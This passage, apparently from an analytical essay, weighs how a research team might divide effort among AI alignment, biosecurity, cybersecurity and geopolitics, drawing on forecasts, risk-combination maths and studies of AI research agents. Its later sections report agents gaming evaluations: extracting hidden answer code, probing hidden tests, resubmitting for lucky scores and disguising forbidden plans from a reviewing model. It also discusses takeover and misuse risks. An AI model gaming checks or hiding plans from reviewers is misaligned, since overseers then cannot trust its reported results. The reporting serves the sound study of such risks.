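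The Singapore participants didn't rank cyber misuse, biological weapons and loss of control against one another. They looked for broad agreement among competing companies and countries, which tends to favour projects that nobody strongly opposes. They also excluded policy research, so most of geopolitics could not appear, however important they thought it was.

The participants' main change from the previous year was to give societal resilience its own heading, because growing misuse had shown the limits of prevention. This change helps the case for defence in cybersecurity and biosecurity. They estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months, and users can remove the safeguards from the downloadable ones. They also noted that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

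None of these exercises compares respirators with alignment research, or either with preventing a war.

### When importance and cost-effectiveness disagree

Gekker and colleagues scored importance and cost-effectiveness separately. Workshop participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given of each rating, and averaged them. Other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for work already under way. The researchers then calculated

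cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This is close to the formula for marginal value, but it counts projects instead of people. Adding 1 avoids the infinite value that the earlier formula gives to an empty field. However, this formula counts a large government programme and a modest research project as one effort each.

The two orders are very different:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
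| --- | --- | --- |
| National strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects model weights and data while in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Analysis of how an AI could attack the computers that run it | 29.13 | 0.65 |
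| Specifications for top-level attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

On importance, protective hardware scores about five times as high as the collection of guidance, but on cost-effectiveness it scores only about a hundredth as high. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which reflects effort and existing work. The denominator is roughly 2,000 for the hardware and 4 for the guidance, so the two differ far more in effort and existing work than in importance. Only the auditing methods rank in the top ten on both measures by raw score.

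A collection of guidance does not justify years of work by five people. Two might finish it in a few months, and it would then come off the list. The hardware could still be worth pursuing, but mostly for an organisation that can afford to build it.

Small gaps in importance scores mean very little. If one participant raised a rating from 4 to 5, that would add 90 points to the total, or 6.4 points to the average of 14 people's scores. The first and fifth projects are only 5.9 points apart, so one such change could reorder the top of the list.

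Three of the researchers also have a financial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments. Irregular's staff helped design the workshop, and auditing methods and attack tests, both close to its business, scored well on cost-effectiveness. The researchers disclosed this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The importance and effort scores came from the invited experts, which also limits the potential for bias.

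### Forecasts on a common scale

Comparing whole risk areas requires the same question about each one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, came closest. Its participants included specialists in each risk and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. They estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median estimates were:

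| Danger | A tenth of humanity dies: superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The two groups' median estimates of the risk of AI extinction differ by a factor of eight, and individual answers vary much more. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that the middle 90% of the tournament's answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered zero.

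The best split of the team depends only on the ratios between the weights given to each risk, so multiplying every weight by ten would not change it. Disagreement about the overall level of danger therefore matters less to a director than it seems. Superforecasters and specialists gave fairly similar ratios for the death of a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought AI was 2.7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause it, and specialists thought AI was four times as likely. For extinction, the specialists' ratio was 3, the same as Toby Ord's, but the superforecasters' was 38.

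The ranking of the risks can also depend on the severity of the catastrophe. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. People who accept these forecasts can therefore still disagree about whether to put nuclear war or AI first.

These estimates are four years old, and AI has since improved faster than the participants expected. Both groups gave AI less than a one-in-ten chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. Correcting for this would probably raise the estimated risk from AI, and might raise the estimated biological risk too. In a later forecasting study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.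 The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to trick and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The biological risk used in the weighting therefore varies about threefold depending on policies that governments and companies have yet to settle.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of AI risks by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks. For every risk, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The researchers estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and the same chance from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. Both estimates assume efforts to reduce the risk, and both exceed 20% without such efforts.

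A cyber-attack that costs $100 billion and a pandemic that kills a million people would each count as one catastrophe, so equal percentages do not justify giving the two risks equal weight. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the damage from the cyber-attack. The two risks may also overlap, so their percentages cannot simply be added.

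The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey's design is more informative because, for many questions, including some on authoritarianism, forecasters estimated the risk under specific scenarios for AI progress. To use invented numbers, if a forecaster gives a danger a 3% chance under slow progress and an 8% chance under fast progress, fast progress adds five percentage points. A director who expects fast progress can use the 8% and ignore the forecaster's own guess about speed.

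### How far the estimates settle the weights

The estimates give a smaller ratio between alignment and biosecurity for a director who cares about any disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people. If alignment keeps its illustrative weight of 10 and research on both risks is equally tractable, the tournament's ratios, which range from 2.7 to 4, give biosecurity a weight between 2.5 and 3.7. The best split then assigns between 5 and 11 of the 20 people to biosecurity.

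A director who counts only extinction has much less evidence to work with. If nobody works on biosecurity, the best split makes an extra person worth 17/110 = 0.155 in each of the other areas. The first person in biosecurity is worth a tenth of that area's weight, so biosecurity gets nobody if its weight is below 1.55, or about a sixth of alignment's. At the specialists' alignment-to-biosecurity ratio of 3, it gets nine people. It gets none at the ratio of about 12 implied by Cotra's 2025 estimates or at the superforecasters' 38. Forecasts can't determine which of the two outcomes the director should count.

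The weight for geopolitics is uncertain by a factor of ten, even counting only nuclear war. The tournament's estimates put the danger from nuclear weapons at between a fifth and twice that from AI, depending on the outcome and the group. With equal tractability, those ratios would give geopolitics an illustrative weight between about 2 and 19, and the best split would assign it anywhere from none to all of the 20 researchers. Geopolitics also includes the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, for which the tournament had no comparable question. The Summit's respondents clearly wanted more work on that risk, but their answers set only a lower limit on its weight.

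Cybersecurity has the least evidence. The tournament did not treat cyber-attacks as a separate cause of mass death, and the security agenda compares cybersecurity projects only with one another. A million deaths and $100 billion in damage differ by a factor of a hundred, so the weight for cybersecurity is at least as uncertain as the weight for geopolitics. Much of the harm from a serious attack might also come through another area, if thieves copied a dangerous model or a state interpreted the attack as an act of war.

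Each risk's weight depends on its size and on how much of it another researcher could remove. The experts in the 2025 survey rated tractability for technical AI research, but nobody has asked one group of people to rate it for all four risks on the same scale. A director could start by asking each of the 20 team members to name the best project they know in each area and guess how much of the risk it would remove, before hearing what the others think. The guesses would be rough, but they would be about work this team could do.

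## How work on one risk changes the others

The formula for splitting the team calculates the value of work in each area separately and adds the results. This is correct only if progress on one risk doesn't affect the value of progress on another. But when several catastrophes could each end everything, preventing one achieves little if another is almost certain. Work in one area can also directly change the danger in another. For example, thieves who copy a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly, so the value of making it behave well depends partly on computer security.

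### When survival requires escaping every risk

Suppose that three independent risks could each cause human extinction, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. People survive only if they escape all three, so the chance of survival is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If the risks are 98%, 91% and 57%, the chances of escaping them are 2%, 9% and 43%, and the chance of surviving all three is less than 0.1%. Cutting the first risk by one percentage point raises the chance of escaping it from 2% to 3%, which increases the overall chance of survival by half. Cutting the third by one point raises the chance of escaping it from 43% to 44%, which increases the overall chance of survival by only about 2%.

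With three risks of 5%, 3% and 1%, cutting any one of them by a percentage point helps about equally. The chance of surviving all three starts at 91.2%, and it rises by 0.96 points if the cut is to the largest risk and 0.92 points if it is to the smallest. In general, a small cut raises the chance of survival by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of escaping all the other risks. That multiplier differs much between risks only when at least one of them is large.

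Reducing one extinction risk makes work on the others more valuable. If there is a 50% chance that an AI takeover ends human control, preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worth half as much as it would be without that risk. Lowering the takeover risk to 25% makes the same biosecurity work worth 1.5 times as much. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people who ignore such background risk overstate the value of preventing extinction. However, a background risk that reduces the value of work in all four areas by the same proportion, such as an asteroid, doesn't change the best split.

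The formula doesn't apply to disasters that leave most people alive, because a second one can still do harm. The formula also requires the risks to be independent. Two independent 10% risks leave an 81% chance of survival, and eliminating one raises it to 90%. If the two catastrophes always happened together, perhaps because a reckless race caused both, the chance of survival would already be 90%, and eliminating only one wouldn't raise it.

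### How people divide money among extinction risks

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested whether people understand this. It asked 2,072 Americans, recruited online, to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent risks. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that likelihood, then divided the money to minimise the chance that any disaster happened. Each person solved six of 120 problems.

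To find the best allocation, Elga and colleagues divide the chance of escaping each risk by the amount the whole budget would add to that chance. The lower this ratio, the more money the risk should get. Suppose there are only two risks, with a 40% chance of escaping the first and a 60% chance of escaping the second, and the whole budget would add 30 points to either. The best allocation gives about $83 million to the first and $17 million to the second. This raises both chances to 65% and the chance of escaping both risks to 42.3%, compared with 41.3% under an even split.

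Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and 1.10 when each of the three gets a third. In the first experiment, with 783 people, the average entropy was 1.03, close to that of a 50/25/25 split (1.04). The best allocations had an entropy of 0.83, close to that of a 70/20/10 split (0.80).

The main mistake was giving too little to the risks people were least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple model to participants' answers and to the best answers. By that measure, they responded to how much money could reduce a risk about 80% as strongly as they should have, but to how dangerous the risk was initially only about 27% as strongly.

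A second experiment tested two other wordings, and neither helped people do better. In the first, 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. In the second, another 492 also saw how many times larger that chance would become if they spent the whole budget on preventing that disaster, which gave them the ratio they needed. Of the people recruited for the second version, 59% failed a check that they were following the task, compared with about a third in the others.

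Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2023), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, suggest almost the opposite tendency. They consider people choosing which of two events to make more likely, when both must happen and one is less likely than the other. They propose that people judge each improvement by its effect on the biggest barrier to success. Perhaps people notice that barrier when they can make only one improvement, but feel they should give everyone something when they divide a budget.

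Elga and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers several complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the chance that any catastrophe happens, so that nobody has to work out in their head how the risks combine. They didn't test this format. Their participants were also laypeople, and the problems assumed that every dollar spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount, whereas the first researchers in a field usually achieve more than later ones. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a research director would divide a team, but the recommendation takes little effort to follow.

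### Why small risks can simply be added

When Elga presented the study on an online forum, a reader called Vasco objected that the example with risks of 98%, 91% and 57% was unrealistic, because he thought the chance of surviving the near future was close to 100%. He argued that even with risks of 10%, a director can add up the reductions with little error and, ignoring diminishing returns, spend everything where a dollar reduces risk most.

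Elga largely agreed. If people have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance slightly is worth 10% more than raising the second by the same amount. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He added that Toby Ord had already made this point in *The Precipice*.

The correction matters to a director who accepts Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that people catastrophically lose control of AI within three years. If, for illustration, the other three areas each carry a 3% risk of a similarly irreversible catastrophe, a given cut in the AI risk is worth 0.97/0.85 = 1.14 times as much as the same cut elsewhere. This raises alignment's illustrative weight from 10 to 11.4 and moves the best split from 0/2/8/10 to about 4/1/7/8. At a 50% risk, which Christiano expects only if developers go as fast as they can, the correction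 nearly doubles the weight and puts about 18 of the 20 people on alignment.

Small risks can also become large over time, since a 2% chance of catastrophe each year amounts to a 64% chance over 50 years. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports an experiment in which participants earned money over 100 rounds but could lose everything in any round. The risk was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and each £0.02 they spent halved it for that round. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, so more of them lost everything than would have with the best strategy. People may therefore underrate the larger dangers even when all the dangers look small. But participants faced one risk at a time, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people would divide a team.

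### When averting one catastrophe makes another less worth averting

Most floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks leave survivors who still have something to lose. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study which of these dangers a society should pay to prevent. They find that preventing one usually makes preventing another less valuable. With extinction risks, preventing one makes preventing another more valuable.

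In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date, so if both happen, people will have a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. The second halving does twice as much harm to welfare as the first, because poorer people find losses harder to bear. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption, now and in future, to avert one catastrophe. Averting either one costs 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test.

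But the society shouldn't pay for both. Once it has averted the first catastrophe, the second would strike people who are better off, so preventing it is worth only 33% of remaining consumption but still costs 35%. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, where higher is better, averting one scores −4.62, averting both −4.73 and averting neither −5.

Their general rule is to choose the set of projects with the highest value of

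(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …)

Here B and K are a project's benefit and cost in welfare. With the same attitude to losses as in the first example, B is b/(1 − b), where b is the largest share of its consumption that the society would give up for the project. K is c/(1 − c), where c is the share it has to give up. The benefits add up while the costs multiply, so each extra project needs a larger benefit to be worth doing.

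Suppose the society would give up half its consumption to avert catastrophe A, which costs a third. It would give up three eighths to avert B or C, each of which costs a fifth. All three pass the test alone, but the best choice leaves out A:

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

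A government that picked the best single project first would choose A and never reach the best result. With many possible projects, the only method that works in general is to compare every combination.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them on its own is worth more than it costs, but with the attitude to losses used above, society should avert only five and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If each halving of consumption does eight times as much harm as the one before, society should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe in the model is rare but severe, so averting it matters much more to a society that strongly dislikes large losses.

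They describe these inputs as rough and largely illustrative. On their figures, averting all seven instead of the best five would also be a fairly small mistake, equal to losing about 0.9% of consumption. A more stable conclusion is that averting the virus is in the best set at every combination of attitude to losses and impatience that they plot. This supports spending public money on pandemic defences, but not necessarily hiring more biosecurity researchers.

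### What carries over to a research team

A research team is too small for this effect to matter directly. Even if all 20 people earned £145,000, the most the AI Security Institute can offer below its senior leaders, their salaries would total £2.9 million a year, which wouldn't make a country noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a limited number of small projects. But it can fail for a much bigger project that the team might recommend, such as better ventilation in every public building. A government would have to compare that proposal with its other plans against catastrophes.

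A worthwhile project may still not justify assigning people to it, because people are scarce. Choosing the most valuable project first can also be a mistake if projects need a minimum number of people. Suppose a director has 20 people. One project needs 12 of them and would reduce risk by 10 units, while two others need 10 people each and would reduce it by 8 units each. If the director started with the most valuable project, the eight people left would be too few for either of the others. Choosing the other two would reduce risk by 16 units instead of 10.

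The framework also accounts for policies that reduce two dangers at once, as when measures against nuclear terrorism also prevent bioterrorism. Such a policy should get credit for both. A team of any size can apply this reasoning, but someone has to estimate how much the work in one area helps or harms the others.

### Obedient systems and malicious users

Progress on alignment could make misuse worse, and this is the clearest case in which reducing one risk could increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider future AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Such an AI might take over if it pursues its own goals. If it reliably does what its users want, a malicious user or government could use it to carry out long, complicated plans that would fail with an unreliable system.

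Some current alignment methods could increase the risk of misuse. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to attackers. Harmlessness training is meant to compensate, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, can also be used to make it less honest.

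The danger depends on who can use each method. Any user can try a deceptive prompt, but further training requires special access, and altering a model's internal activity requires direct access to the model. Developers can use all three methods, and so can a government that can give them orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI without making misuse easier. One is to align a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that it refuses to help one group dominate the rest. Another is to give it goals with clear limits, such as completing one task by tonight. Even if it is imperfectly aligned, such a system has less reason to gather power, and the limits don't give its users more control. However, anyone who can retrain a system can replace its goals, and companies have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals.

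They are more hopeful about robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it. They also favour methods that monitor and restrict AI systems without assuming that the systems are aligned. If a model's original goals were bad, robustness may make it harder to correct. Many safety researchers instead want a system that always accepts correction, but whoever gains control of such a system can redirect it.

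Their last proposal is better governance, including outside risk assessments before release, legal liability and identity checks on customers. These measures should reduce the risks of both AI misuse and AI takeover. Checks on powerful people become more valuable as alignment succeeds, because only a system that obeys can help a president or chief executive seize power. A director who expects alignment to go well therefore has more reason to hire for geopolitics.

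The trade-off is real but a weak objection to adding alignment researchers. Companies already make models helpful because customers pay for it, so an outside team adds little to that work. A project that detects deception or tests whether agents stay within their permissions helps attackers much less than a cheaper way to make models follow orders would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and say that even if alignment techniques always increase misuse, they may be worth using.

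A director can subtract the expected harm of extra misuse from alignment's weight. Suppose the director gives alignment an illustrative weight of 20 but thinks the extra misuse cancels 30% of the benefit. The weight falls to 14, and the best split changes from about 18 people on alignment and 2 on biosecurity to 10 on alignment, 5 on biosecurity and 5 on geopolitics. Because eight people move on the basis of one uncertain percentage, the director should estimate that percentage separately for each project.

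### Stolen weights and broken agreements

Anyone who steals a model's weights can retrain it for their own purposes, just as its designers could. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that training a leading model already cost around $100 million, which gives thieves a strong motive. They also note that the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

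Theft can also undermine an agreement between states. A government that has promised not to train a dangerous model could steal one instead. Inspectors looking for the power use of a large training run would find nothing. They would have to detect the computers running the stolen model, which is harder.

The value of alignment and geopolitics work therefore depends partly on security. For example, if a reliable alignment method had a 20% chance of arriving in time, and there were a 70% chance that nobody would steal and retrain an important model, the chance of both would be 14%. Raising the chance of avoiding theft and retraining to 80% would bring this to 16%, the same gain as raising the chance of finding the method in time from 20% to about 23%.

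### A race leaves every area less time

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that competition between companies or states increases all kinds of AI risk, so slowing the race would give researchers in every area more time.

The logarithmic formula gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. Suppose that every area in the illustrative example has a three-year deadline, outsiders keep working at the same rate, and an agreement adds a fourth year. Each area then gets a third more work. The illustrative weights add up to 20, so the total benefit is 20 × ln(4/3) = 5.75 units. By comparison, the whole team of 20 adds 4.16 units when divided in the best way.

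One researcher has little influence on whether states reach an agreement, so the argument for geopolitics is weaker than it may look. Someone who raised the chance of the extra year by one percentage point would add 0.058 units, about a third of the 0.167 that another researcher adds in any of the four areas. A geopolitics researcher would have to raise that chance by about three points for the effect on the other areas to double the researcher's value. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of the delay, because delaying AI doesn't delay natural pandemics.

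### Giving cybersecurity part of the credit

The director can allow for these effects by adding them to an area's weight. In the illustrative example, alignment has a weight of 10 and cybersecurity 2. If 10% of the benefit counted under alignment actually comes from work that stops people from stealing models and rogue agents from escaping, cybersecurity's weight rises from 2 to 3.

| Share of alignment's benefit credited to cybersecurity | Cybersecurity's weight | Best split |
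| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0/2/8/10 |
| 10% | 3 | about 0/6.5/6.5/7 |
| 20% | 4 | 0/10/5/5 |
| 30% | 5 | about 0/13/4/3 |

Alignment's weight should fall by the amount credited to cybersecurity, so that the same benefit isn't counted twice. This doesn't change the split in this example, because alignment already has no researchers. But if someone gives alignment a weight of 20, moving 10% of that weight to cybersecurity changes their best split from about 18 researchers on alignment and 2 on biosecurity to about 12 on alignment, 6 on cybersecurity and 2 on biosecurity.

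The credit applies only to some security work, such as protecting model weights or designing ways to shut down rogue agents. It mostly doesn't apply to helping hospitals update their software. Security researchers should therefore work on the neglected problems on Chaver's shortlist.

Other areas can get credit too. Well-aligned research agents might help with vaccines, software and treaty checks. If alignment's weight grows by a fifth of the other three areas' combined original weights to reflect this, it rises from 10 to 12. With cybersecurity's weight at 3, the best split is then roughly 3/5.5/5.5/6, which is close to even. If the credits raised every area's weight by the same percentage, the best split wouldn't change.

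Nobody has measured these percentages, so a director is better off comparing a few ways to split the whole team under different assumptions, as Elga and colleagues recommend. The table shows the share of the best possible benefit that each split achieves in the illustrative example. In the last column, 20% of alignment's weight moves to cybersecurity.

| Split | No credit to cybersecurity | 20% credit |
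| --- | --- | --- |
| 0/2/8/10 | 100% | 89% |
| 0/10/5/5 | 89% | 100% |
| 5/5/5/5 | 95% | 90% |
| 0/6/7/7 | 97% | 97% |

If the director makes the wrong assumption about how much of alignment's benefit depends on security, choosing the best split for that assumption loses about 11% of the benefit. The 0/6/7/7 split loses only 3% under either assumption, so the director can use it without settling the question first.

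## What research agents have achieved so far

The case for an agents-first approach depends on how much work people can delegate, how fast agents do it and how long the results take to check. Researchers have measured parts of this for alignment and for ordinary software development, which overlaps with cybersecurity. There is much less evidence for biosecurity and geopolitics. Several of the most striking figures come from AI companies describing their own agents and staff.

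### Repairing alignment failures that a test can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train alignment failures out of small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Chen and Kirchner list Anthropic as an affiliation, so this is partly the company's own result, although the code is public.

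For each failure, four agents surveyed the published methods, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. They could read one another's results on a shared forum. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

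The score on one benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that did poorly on any one benchmark got a low score overall. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 5% of three gaps gives 34%, compared with 62% for an ordinary average. They rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

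For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. So the agents probably did more than learn the tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

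They also ran an early trial closer to what an AI company would want. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands. But the 65% probably overstates the agent's success, because it chose its methods using the same audit. The unfinished model had also already had some alignment training.

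### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. At about $4 an hour for each of the five agents, a search of that length cost roughly $130 in model fees, not counting the GPUs.

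The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods and built on the ones that worked, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and improved every benchmark. Some of those researchers might well have succeeded on a second attempt.

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

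Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. For failures that people can already measure, an experienced researcher would therefore probably do more good by improving the tests than by suggesting methods.

Many important failures don't have such tests. New or rare failures have no benchmark, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. An agent can make dozens of attempts in a weekend if each takes half an hour, but it can't finish even one if each takes three days.

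### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on work that no benchmark can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed from what the model was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to GPUs and the open internet. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

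The reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

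The agents' judgement was much worse. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. An AI reviewer rejected their drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

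Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had argued publicly that AI is a normal technology. But the group included staff from the AI Security Institute, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models, which may do better.

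Chen's agents and Kirgis's ran on the same model, so their different results probably have more to do with the task than with the model's ability. Chen's agents received a score after each attempt, so they could see whether the idea had worked. Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether an experiment had failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was badly designed. A director can already have agents search for a fix when the failure is measurable. An experienced person still needs to decide whether the evidence answers an open question, and Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and agents to miss mistakes in these decisions.

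### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic calculated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no human takes part. Claude counts as leading at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, or above. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked at AL5.

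Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. A constant bias in the ratings could not explain such a steep rise, but a change in what staff write down could explain part of it, because people who hand more work to agents also leave more records of doing so.

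The index doesn't give a productivity multiplier. If the 26% were the only work researchers delegated, and agents did it instantly and without supervision, each researcher would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as productive. The true figure could be higher, because AL3 work saves time too, or lower, because supervising agents takes time.

OpenAI found that, over six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the figure doesn't measure how much time checking took. It also doesn't include the time people lost on tasks that failed.

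OpenAI's other measures suggest that agents help most with technical chores. Researchers post fewer requests for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which may explain part of the increase.

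Agents have also become good at reproducing published experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A small team could use agents to check its own papers before release, but an agent can reproduce a result without noticing that the experiment tested the wrong thing.

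Staff surveys are another common source of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A director who wants to know how much agents speed up the team should therefore time a sample of similar projects with and without them instead of asking people how much faster they feel. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it, which is a good reason to take the 26% seriously even though nothing has reached AL5.

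### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

Cheating can make even an independent measurement hard to use. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it added code to its early submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check.

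| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

These estimates range from about a day and a half to almost seven working weeks. METR considers none of them robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

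Cheating was much rarer in the alignment experiment, where Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only a lucky resubmission reached the top three, and none of the cheating attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their two main runs, where the agents withdrew attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

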